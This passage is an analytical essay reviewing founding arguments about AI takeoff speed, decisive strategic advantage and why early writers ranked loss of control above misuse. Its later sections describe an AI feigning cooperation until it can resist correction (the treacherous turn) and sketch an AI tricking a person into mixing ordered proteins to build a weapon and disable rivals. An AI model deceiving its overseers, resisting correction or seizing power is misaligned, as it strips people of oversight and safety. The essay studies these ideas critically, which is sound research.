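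Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so whatever separates the two species did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. The brain also uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a better neural algorithm had let our ancestors do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking had been worth little, evolution should have shrunk the brain to save energy. The brain grew instead, and Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

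He also noted that the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, the later step should have taken longer.

One objection is that natural selection may have begun to favor intelligence much more strongly, hiding a rise in the difficulty of improving it. Yudkowsky accepted that selection had probably intensified, but thought genetics limited how much this could explain. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance of spreading throughout a population, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 768 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen very far, evolution would have nearly stopped.

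He then applied feedback to this record, with a mind's own intelligence supplying the effort in place of evolution. If steady selection had produced steady gains, so that intelligence was proportional to total effort, each gain would speed up the next and growth would become exponential. But if intelligence had risen only with the logarithm of total effort, feedback would hardly help.

This is probably the best evidence in the founding texts against an early fizzle, but it does not establish an explosion. Exponential growth can have a doubling time of a week or a century, and we cannot learn from fossils which applies to software. Evolution also selects for reproduction, not the ability to design minds. Yudkowsky himself noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and concluded that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolutionary history.

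He argued that engineers should find it easier to increase intelligence than evolution did because they can plan ahead. Evolution has very rarely produced a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is of little use to an animal, but an engineer can imagine the finished design. His argument is plausible for machines we understand, but he also wrote that we do not understand well how hard it is to improve general problem-solving. He conceded that his model made only vague qualitative predictions.

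### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human-level intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. In 1960, researchers fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, but population growth slowed long before then.

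His leading objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was below one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteen-fold. AIs doing research would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

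Taken alone, though, this does not rule out an explosion, because diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if the effort needed for each doubling grows at least as fast as the effort available. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, growing about three-million-fold, and each doubling needed only about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If research effort had also doubled each time, as it might if the researchers were AIs running on those chips, each doubling would have arrived sooner than the last.

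Thorstad rightly criticizes Bostrom's box for assuming that constant effort produced the historical doublings. But putting the eighteen-fold rise in effort into Bostrom's equation only delays the point at which it reaches infinity from 18 months to about 23. Thorstad also says that the recalcitrance of hardware has risen, which is true only if every doubling counts as an equal step. By Bostrom's definition it fell, because the last doubling added vastly more capacity than the first for only eighteen times the effort.

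Thorstad's stronger objection is that each doubling of hardware may add only the same fixed amount of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains. If that holds for AI research too, Bostrom's box greatly overstates the feedback.

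The best reply to Thorstad's objection is that twice as much hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is smarter. How much this helps depends on how well the copies can divide the work. Yudkowsky was skeptical of sheer numbers, quoting the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He expected larger, faster or better-designed minds to matter more, which makes his argument more vulnerable to Thorstad's objection than one that relies on copying.

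Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Better AI may need more electricity, raw materials and factories, and an AI could not make any of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent system, unlike uranium, would look for ways around an obstacle. It might well find some, but nobody can assume it always would. A tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of research into a year, so a bottleneck of this size makes a takeoff within days much less likely but doesn't rule out one that takes a few years.

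Thorstad is most convincing when he argues that the proponents offered little positive evidence. He examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Brain emulations would probably improve quickly at first, and AI systems would benefit from more data and better hardware, but Bostrom does not show that any of these gains would be large and lasting enough for a fast takeoff. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that an AI might suddenly improve once its general reasoning took over from its specialized skills. Thorstad replies that these suggestions mostly restate the hypothesis.

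Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's main example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped create the computer. As Thorstad says, one case from the start of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement.

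In a later version for *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad softened his description of the growth assumptions from "implausible" to "undersupported." He also stated explicitly that his objections do not show an explosion to be physically impossible. They place the burden of proof on its proponents. That is fair for the hypothesis he describes, in which machines may end up as far above us as we are above mice. But a system could become dangerous well before that. A million copies of something slightly better than the best human researchers would be a huge change, even if progress stopped there.

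### Fast, discontinuous and local

The founding texts often treat three separate claims about takeoff as one. A takeoff is fast if it takes little time. It is discontinuous if capability jumps well above its earlier trend. It is local if the gains stay with one project or system.

The takeoff in Bostrom's box is fast in the everyday sense, but capacity follows a continuous curve with no jump at the crossover. Elsewhere in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, he describes a true discontinuity. If programmers lack only one key insight, "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level" once they find it. The jump could happen without any self-improvement, and ordinary slow progress might follow it.

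Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow range in between. Almost nothing would seem to happen until an AI crossed that threshold. If he was right, steady progress beforehand would give little reassurance, though it would also be little evidence for his view.

A takeoff can be fast, or involve a sudden jump, without being local. Yudkowsky reported that Hanson expected the world economy to double every one to twelve months after AI arrived. That growth would be extremely fast but spread across many firms and machines. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later defined even a "slow" takeoff in terms of economic growth far faster than today's. Conversely, one secret project could hold a monopoly for twenty years while its AI improved slowly.

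The arguments for a fast takeoff do little to show that it would happen within a single project. Feedback can operate inside one laboratory or across an industry whose members buy, copy or steal each other's improvements. Anyone who has the software can use spare hardware if they can pay for the hardware. Bostrom's formula includes effort from the outside world, and it works equally well if I stands for the combined ability of a thousand competing systems.

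Yudkowsky gave a separate reason to think that one project could be enough. Most people are not scientists, most scientists are not working on the problem at hand, and those who are duplicate each other's work and lose time to bureaucracy. He therefore suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computers to do as much effective thinking on the relevant problems as all of human civilization. If so, one AI project might outpace the world's human researchers. But its rivals could buy the same computers and, with similar software, would gain the same advantage over those researchers.

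## How a lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage

Rival projects could take off at the same time, so Yudkowsky and Bostrom needed a reason to think that a project with a small early lead would end up in control. Yudkowsky thought the first AI to pass a certain threshold could stop all the others. Bostrom thought the leading project might complete its takeoff before the second project began its own.

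### The first-mover effect

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described a "first-mover effect," in which the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence. The effect assumes that the first AI across the threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can keep later, hostile AIs from arising or doing harm if it is friendly.

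The obvious threshold is the point at which self-improvement sustains itself, but Yudkowsky allowed for others. In one of his examples, two AIs are almost equally advanced. The first solves protein folding three days before the second, develops nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those six hours to disable its rival. A tiny lead is enough in this case if it produces a weapon that works within hours.

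Yudkowsky sketched how an AI with only an internet connection might get such a weapon. It would design proteins that fold into useful shapes, order the matching DNA from a commercial laboratory, and pay or trick someone into mixing what the laboratory sent back. This would produce a crude molecular machine that could build better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that the first turnaround would take about a week, which would feel like more than 19,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours. He assumed that such a mind would think of a better plan than his.

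The one-week timetable is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's sketch. Thinking faster does not make a laboratory work faster, so an AI whose first ten batches of protein failed would have had to wait for the laboratory to make each one. The timetable works only if the AI can get nearly everything right from theory. Yudkowsky answered such objections by saying that a clever enough system would find another path whenever one was blocked. He may be right, but nobody can test a claim about paths that no human has thought of. Programs such as AlphaFold now predict the shapes of most natural proteins, and nothing like his scenario has followed. This is only slight evidence against the scenario, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool that does not make plans.

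His historical example was our own species. Chimpanzees are very close to us in evolutionary terms, yet humans ended up with all the technology because they got there a little earlier. The example shows that a small difference between minds can produce an enormous difference in power. It is less useful for judging the value of a head start, because chimpanzees were not following the same path a few months behind. A rival AI project might copy the leader's techniques, hire its engineers or steal the design of its AI, and chimpanzees had no equivalent way to catch up with humans.

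The first-mover effect also shaped what Yudkowsky thought people should do. If AIs grow slowly and no single one can cause a global catastrophe, it is enough for most developers to build friendly ones, and laws can help. He called this a majoritarian strategy. If the first mover decides everything, one group has to build a friendly AI before anyone else builds a powerful AI to a lower standard. He called this a local strategy and thought it was technically much harder but politically easier, because raising a hundred million dollars is easier than changing global politics.

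He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely case, though he admitted he could not calculate the odds. He also argued, as a precaution, that plans made for slow growth fail catastrophically if there is a first mover, while work on making the first AI friendly should still be useful if growth turns out to be slow. That is probably true of the technical work. But a group that believes the first AI decides everything has a reason to hurry and to keep its methods secret. If the belief is false, the group has helped to start a race for no benefit.

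### The length of the takeoff and the gap between projects

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom began by comparing how long a takeoff lasts with how far the second project trails the first. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the second project is months behind, the first will almost certainly finish before the second starts. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. For takeoffs of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

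To estimate the likely gap, he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
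| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The dates and the gap for the fusion bomb do not match. The Soviet Union tested a weaker design in 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The 36-month gap is the time to the 1955 test.

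Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical, longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. That is reasonable for the six cases, but they are all races between two superpowers with large budgets and active spies. The table also records only when the second country first succeeded. None of these leads gave its holder control of the world, not even the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The table therefore supports the claim that a takeoff of a few days would probably happen in one project at a time, but it gives no reason to expect a takeoff that fast.

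Leads used to last much longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, and revealing the method was punishable by death. Bostrom thought knowledge now spreads much faster, and that globalization and surveillance might shorten leads further. But he also gave a software example in which secrecy worked for a while. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers already knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics didn't publish them until 1976 and 1978.

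Imitation normally helps the projects that are behind. Bostrom compared the leader to a cyclist who faces the wind while the others ride in the shelter behind. A rider who drops too far back loses that shelter, and a project too far behind might likewise be unable to understand or use the leader's advances. The leader might also stop its secrets from leaking, or sabotage its competitors. An AI would be better than a company at keeping secrets, because its parts need not have conflicting interests and a rival could not bribe one of them to talk.

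He then showed how a lead could become decisive in a takeoff that was not especially fast. Suppose it takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After nine months, the AI reaches the crossover, where it takes over most of its own improvement, and three months later it reaches strong superintelligence. If the leading project is six months ahead, it gets there while the second project is still three months short of the crossover. The two takeoffs overlap, but the leader has time to disable its rival. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) examines whether a lead can become decisive in an even slower takeoff.

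If a second project followed the growth curve from Bostrom's numerical example in chapter 4, six months behind the first, the leader would be only about 1.26 times as capable as the follower when it reached the crossover. By the time the leader reached 1,000 times the crossover level, the follower would be at 3.8 times that level, and the leader would be about 260 times as capable. At that point, the leader would be 40 times as capable as a follower only one month behind. The gap in capability widens only because growth accelerates while the delay stays the same, so this argument is exactly as strong as the case for acceleration.

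It also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom wrote that a rival might need many months to switch to a better method even if it could watch the leader closely. In the 2014 online reading group on the book, a participant called Larks asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Another participant answered some years later that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit only certain hardware. Delays like these could preserve a lead through a takeoff of a few weeks, but would be unlikely to preserve one for years.

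Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her guide to chapter 5 for that group, noted that before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leading AI still comes from the outside world. If the AI is improving fast, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast, so the leader may reach the crossover with less of a head start than one would think.

### What a lag is worth

Simpler growth makes the role of speed even clearer. Let every project's capability double at the same steady rate, and let the second project repeat the leader's progress after a fixed lag. The leader's advantage is then

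ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Month | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| Week | 20 | about 170,000 | about 5 quadrillion |

A four-month lead, the gap in Bostrom's satellite and missile races, gives the leader almost no advantage if capability doubles every year, but an overwhelming one if it doubles every week. The last figure in the table mostly shows that growth this fast would hit some physical limit within a year.

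If both projects stop growing at the same level, the follower catches up four months after the leader stops, and the ratio between them returns to one. The advantage is therefore temporary, and the leader has to act before it closes to make it permanent. A leader that needs two years to build factories or weapons gains little from being 170,000 times ahead for four months.

A capability ratio does not measure power. The American economy is many hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, but a few nuclear warheads are enough to make attacking North Korea very unattractive. Conversely, a country only slightly ahead overall could gain an enormous advantage if its lead included a reliable way to find every enemy submarine. Anyone who infers domination from a capability ratio has to explain what the leader can do with the capability and why its rivals could not prevent it. *Counter considerations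 on AI arms races*, an essay on rivalry between the United States and China, treats the claim that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage as a premise that needs its own argument.

The system with the capability may not be a single actor either. Grace imagined AI so good that all its copies together were worth more than the rest of humanity's work. If its maker sold those copies to thousands of organizations, each pursuing its own goals, the AI would be everywhere and nobody would have a decisive advantage. She thought new technologies usually spread this way. She noted that the inventor of writing might have seen it as a tool for rapid self-improvement, but would probably have been foolish to hoard it in the hope of taking over the world.

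In a guest contribution to the same guide, Christiano tried to estimate how large an advantage would be enough. A small group does less research than everyone else combined unless its better technology makes up for the difference in size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. By the formula above, a four-month lead would give a team that advantage only if capability doubled about every nine days.

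One participant, diegocaleiro, objected that an AI might not need to match the whole economy if it could overcome the world's armies, and that it might steal what it could not produce. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than those armies. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which requires a lot of expensive equipment, so governments were more likely to seize a successful firm's assets than the reverse. As an exception, he allowed that if some narrow kind of research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

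Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange as long as other people can see what is happening and respond. Another participant gave the example of a hedge fund secretly building an AI that is superhuman at trading, hacking and reading business documents. Competitors notice their losses at once and regulators investigate, while the AI still doesn't know how to fight a war or influence politicians. Christiano's argument is weaker if the AI can acquire those skills before it shows any of them, as Yudkowsky imagined.

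The best historical evidence that a small group could take over was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of subjects. Others objected that European diseases killed much of the population and that many local enemies of the empires fought on the Spanish side. Daniel Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could find human allies too, and might manipulate one side in a war and be in charge when it ended. His reply is good, and the conquests do show that a small force with better weapons can win through politics as well as fighting. But Spain's European rivals had similar ships and guns, and the conquests did not let Spain dominate them. To become a singleton, a leader has to beat its closest competitor as well as the countries furthest behind.

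### Hanson and Yudkowsky on locality

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this step in late 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to bring rapid growth, but they disagreed about whether that growth would be local.

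Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to develop them in secret, selling at most a few minor patents, until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and why a small team of AIs should seem more likely to succeed.

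His strongest example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later, in San Francisco, he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, videoconferencing, email and linked text. Few people have understood the next big technology so early or in so much detail. Yet the tools do not seem to have made his team dramatically more productive, even at building more tools, and the team did not come close to taking over anything. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

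Hanson doubted that a few extra insights would have helped. He thought most tools need thousands of small improvements, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that a closed team cuts itself off from them. He took the same view of AI. He argued that much of what makes a mind capable is the knowledge it has accumulated, and he admired Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In a passage Grace quotes, he said that he had worked on AI for nine years without seeing the choice of one architecture (the overall design of a system) over other reasonable ones make a huge difference.

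Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when early wins bring resources for later ones, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards that make leaked ideas easy to use, and when firms depend on each other for parts, since a supplier then profits from the winner's success. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more widely. Hanson attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

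Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list but objected that it left out the most important one. He called this factor recursivity, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Engelbart's tools did not change their designers' brains, so his team lacked the feedback that Yudkowsky expected from AI. He also thought that AI projects might have very different designs, making it harder to use each other's ideas, and that their developers might have less reason to share than Engelbart had when he showed the mouse to fellow scientists. An AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could also keep other AIs off them.

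His strongest example was again the human brain, a change in architecture that gave one species control over all the others. Trade could not spread the benefits to other species, because a lion cannot acquire the genes for human language.

Neither example is a good model of AI. Engelbart's team had almost none of the feedback that Yudkowsky cared about, so its failure is weak evidence about machines that do their own research. Human evolution had very strong effects, but it involved none of the leaks and trade that Hanson cared about. A self-improving AI in a competitive industry would have both the feedback and the leaks, and neither example shows which would matter more. Hanson's point about small improvements is still the better guide to ordinary engineering. Yudkowsky's view depends on AI ceasing to be ordinary engineering before competitors can respond.

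We can infer from their arguments what evidence should change each man's mind. Hanson wrote that he could not recall a small team that had suddenly gained great power from tools that improved one another, so a clear example would count against his view. By his own list, so would an AI whose superiority came from one or two design choices that competitors could neither see nor copy. Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to a lack of feedback, so he should expect a different result when feedback is strong. If AIs did most of the work of improving AI and several projects still stayed close in capability, that would be evidence for Hanson's view.

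### Whether the winner would use its advantage

A project that could take over the world might decide not to. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thought it may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favored threatening or launching a first strike to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' veto in nuclear matters. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union.

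It is hard to tell whether this was restraint or weakness. A member of the reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it could hardly have done so. If the American advantage was never decisive, the case can't show much about how people behave when they have one that is.

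Bostrom thought that several things that tend to deter people from exploiting a lead might not deter a machine. People usually value additional resources less the more they already have. Few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. An AI whose goal was to maximize something might accept such gambles. Many people also follow moral rules whatever the payoff, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. People also hesitate because revolutions often turn out differently from what their leaders promised, whereas a superintelligence might predict the result more accurately.

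Conspirators also have to worry about each other. In Bostrom's example, sixty people out of a hundred seize power and exclude the remaining forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a good reason to keep to the existing rules. A single AI with consistent goals would not have this problem.

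These are good reasons to think that an AI could lack human restraints, but not that it would. Bostrom says that the restraints "need not" apply, and he leaves what an AI would want to other chapters. An AI with modest goals, or with firm rules against seizing power, might be as cautious as any government. The argument about conspirators also assumes that the copies making up a system would not come to want different things. If they did, they might have trouble coordinating.

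The last restraint is the harm a takeover would cause, and here people and machines differ little. World conquest with atomic bombs would have been monstrous, but Bostrom asked readers to imagine a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone. He thought a first strike would then be far more tempting. He was not sure there would be a convincing moral objection if the leader could persuade other nations to disarm voluntarily and aimed to create a fair world government that benefited everyone. His conclusion applies to any "future power with superintelligence," which could be a government.

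In chapter 5, Bostrom also expected a state that saw an intelligence explosion coming to nationalize the projects on its territory, and perhaps to steal or destroy those abroad. Such intervention would make a state more likely to win the race and a private laboratory less likely. He distinguished the group that builds a system from the group that controls it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they worked for the army, which answered to the president and ultimately to the voters. The main uncertainty was whether officials would notice in time, because Bostrom thought that AI research required only a personal computer and that a small team might make the final breakthrough.

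### A world with several powers

Bostrom accepted that several superintelligent powers might emerge from the takeoff with none of them in control, which he called a multipolar outcome. He devoted chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* to this possibility, drawing heavily on Hanson's work, and did not find it reassuring.

If machines could do nearly every job more cheaply than people, wages would fall below what a person needs to live. Bostrom compared workers to horses. Cars and tractors reduced the number of horses in the United States from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people own capital and can vote. Capital had long earned about 30 percent of world income, and in this scenario it would earn almost all of a much larger total, so even small savings could become a fortune. In the longer run, copying could drive incomes down to subsistence, a danger Bostrom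 had described in 2004. Humans might also earn lower returns on their capital than machines that invested better.

Even if several powers emerged from the first takeoff, one might later become dominant. The first superintelligences could be uploads, which might then invent self-improving AI or a new weapon. Two powers might complete the first takeoff a few days apart without either becoming dominant. But if research then ran thousands of times faster, the next breakthrough might take only hours, so a lead of a few days would be a long one.

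Under the formula for lags, this argument could fail if everything speeds up a thousandfold, including spying and imitation, because the lag would shrink as much as the doubling time and the ratio between them would stay the same. Bostrom acknowledged that faster diffusion would cancel the effect, and wrote that the new breakthrough would have to be fast compared with everything else at the time.

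He thought a leader might also be more willing to strike in such a world. Digital minds that could restore lost copies from backups would be harder to deter, even with a counterattack that destroyed nine-tenths of them. Large organizations might also become easier to run. Shulman had suggested that groups of copied minds could be so devoted to a common goal that members would delete themselves when they were no longer useful. A state could fill its army and police with billions of copies of one carefully tested, loyal mind, enough to assign an officer to every resident. It could replace each copy before its opinions changed. Shulman noted that this could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny.

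Chapter 11 makes a lasting balance of power seem less likely, but it does not support the original forecast. Most of these routes to a singleton begin in a world that already has several superintelligent powers, each with a reason to watch the others. Bostrom also argued that a machine revolution would be so disruptive that the resulting uncertainty makes a singleton more plausible. This is a weak argument for unification because, as he acknowledged, the same disruption could break up existing powers.

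The powers might instead unite by treaty, so that nobody would need a decisive advantage. Besides avoiding wars and wasteful races, they could test each new generation of AI properly before using it. The obstacle would be cheating, which reliable lie detectors might help inspectors catch. But Bostrom imagined a leader who orders a secret weapons program, tells subordinates to hide it even from the leader, and then erases the memory of the order. He was unsure whether inspection would become easier overall, because digital minds could design a weapon without leaving much physical evidence.

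## How the assumptions made misuse and power concentration look secondary

By 2002 Bostrom had warned that a small group might rule the world through an obedient superintelligence, and by 2004 people were asking Yudkowsky about terrorist programmers. Yet both men put most of their effort into the danger of machines that nobody controls. None of the founding texts sets out the full reasoning for this ranking, but a reader can assemble it from several of them:

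1. Nobody can misuse a system that nobody can direct, so control comes first.
2. There is only one attempt, because a system may behave well until it is too strong to correct.
3. The takeoff leaves too little time for politics, so everything depends on what one project has prepared beforehand.
4. AI below the critical threshold can do only limited harm, whoever uses it.
5. A well-designed AI would not depend on its programmers for its values, so whose values it serves is a matter of design.

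### Control before politics

Yudkowsky (2004) made the bluntest statement about control in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, writing that without a technical solution, the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome." In his example, programmers train an AI on pictures of smiling people, and it fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces, however kind the programmers are. He compared arguing about which values to give an AI to planning the victory party before the revolution.

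People sometimes asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He said he would worry about terrorists after he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-meaning university researchers with millions in venture capital, because he thought the outcome would be the same and the researchers were far more likely to build one first.

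Muehlhauser and Salamon had the same emphasis eight years later. Their 2012 paper ends with ways to make a "controlled intelligence explosion" more likely than an uncontrolled one, but this contrast leaves open who would be in control.

This reasoning works for a system that is completely out of control, but control comes in degrees. An AI might reliably write computer viruses on request, which is all a terrorist needs, even while its makers have no idea what it would do with the power to run the world.

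It also doesn't follow that work on control should be done first. By the time engineers learn how to make a superintelligence obey, somebody will already own the project, pay the engineers and hold the passwords. If the takeoff is fast, rules about who may give the orders have to exist before then, and they take years to negotiate.

### One attempt and the treacherous turn

In his 2008 chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky retold a story about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The researchers trained it on half of their 200 photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. But the army found that it did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. Yudkowsky warned that the story may be a legend, but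 the problem it illustrates is real.

He then imagined an AI trained to produce smiling human faces. In the laboratory, it can do this only by carrying out the tasks its makers give it, so it looks helpful. Once it is smarter than they are and has nanotechnology, it can fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles instead. During development, the programmers can change its code without its permission, but later it would resist and probably win.

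This AI never lies to anyone; the same goal leads to different behavior when its situation changes. The Singularity Institute had also warned of deliberate deception in 2010, and Bostrom called it a "treacherous turn" in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*. An AI with goals its makers would reject has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because otherwise they would shut it down or change it. It gets better at seeming helpful as it becomes more intelligent, and it stops cooperating once nobody can stop it. Bostrom imagined developers who have watched AI become safer as it became smarter, for instance in driverless cars, and who treat good behavior in a sealed test environment as the last proof they need. The test can't distinguish an AI with good goals from a patient AI with bad ones, because both would behave the same way.

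If this is right, alignment differs from most problems of crime and abuse. Police and courts can learn from one fraud how to prevent the next, but nobody would get a second chance with a superintelligence. That is a strong reason to work on alignment early.

The strength of the argument about AI deception depends on the speed of the takeoff. To succeed, an AI that starts out too simple to deceive anyone must become skilled enough to fool everyone without getting caught along the way. It could easily do so if this stage lasts an afternoon, but if it lasts for years, across many different systems, somebody will probably notice some clumsy attempts. That is only partly reassuring, since developers who train away the clumsy attempts may be left with the skillful ones.

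People make treacherous turns too. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte swore to uphold the constitution when he became president of France in December 1848. Three years later, when the constitution barred him from a second term, he used the army to seize power, and a year after that he became emperor. If the head of a project controls the only superintelligence, there is also only one chance to choose that person. Their good behavior beforehand would be weak evidence for the same reason that the machine's is.

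The treacherous turn is also a problem for the claim that nobody can misuse a system nobody controls. While it pretends to be loyal, an AI would carry out its owner's orders, including orders to spy on rivals or rob a bank. The owner could do a great deal of harm before discovering that they did not control it.

### Too little time for politics

Yudkowsky applied his distinction between local and majoritarian strategies to risks of every kind, and added a third category, unanimous strategies. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as voters or governments, to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses to go along. By this test, speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, and stopping one altogether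 is usually unanimous and therefore hopeless.

He thought the nature of AI determines which kind can work, and that people have no more choice about it than about the speed of light.

| What AI turns out to be like | What would work |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from the rest | Majoritarian: most developers build friendly AI |
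| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and a single friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | Easy local: someone builds one friendly AI |
| The first AI past a threshold can destroy humanity if it is unfriendly and protect humanity if it is friendly | Difficult local: the first such AI is friendly |
| One AI can destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous: nobody ever builds a bad one |

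The third row is the first-mover effect, which Yudkowsky thought was most likely, and he concluded, "The first AI must be Friendly." He compared planning for this case to building a bridge for trucks. Such a bridge can also carry cars, but one built for cars may collapse under a truck.

He also considered the possibility that intelligence wouldn't jump sharply, though summaries often leave this out. In that case, he expected that people could switch to the majoritarian strategy. Researchers would copy each other's successes. Laws could require them to report publicly how they keep their AI friendly, and could punish those whose systems do damage. Such laws wouldn't prevent every mistake, but they might be enough. His low opinion of politics therefore explicitly depended on his forecast of how fast intelligence would increase.

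The institute's other writings show a similar preference for technical work. Yudkowsky ended *Creating Friendly AI* with a policy chapter, where he compared the progress of friendly AI with that of other technologies, computing power, unfriendly AI and public awareness. In the headings, he marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and selective support with a plus. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce.

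A short takeoff could still come after a long period in which to prepare, which weakens this part of the argument. A week is too short to pass a law or to work out from scratch how to align a superintelligence, so both the law and the alignment method would need to be ready in advance. Yudkowsky thought a political movement needs decades. More than a decade passed between *Creating Friendly AI* and *Superintelligence*, and the takeoff still had not begun.

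The remaining reason to favor technical work is that a small group can do it more easily than change world politics. That was true for the Singularity Institute, but it is less true for a legislator, a diplomat or a large foundation.

The local strategy also concentrates power. In it, a small group builds a machine that can stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and the rest of the world has to hope that the group means well. The more seriously one takes the strategy, the more it matters who is in the group and who can overrule them.

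### Harm below the threshold

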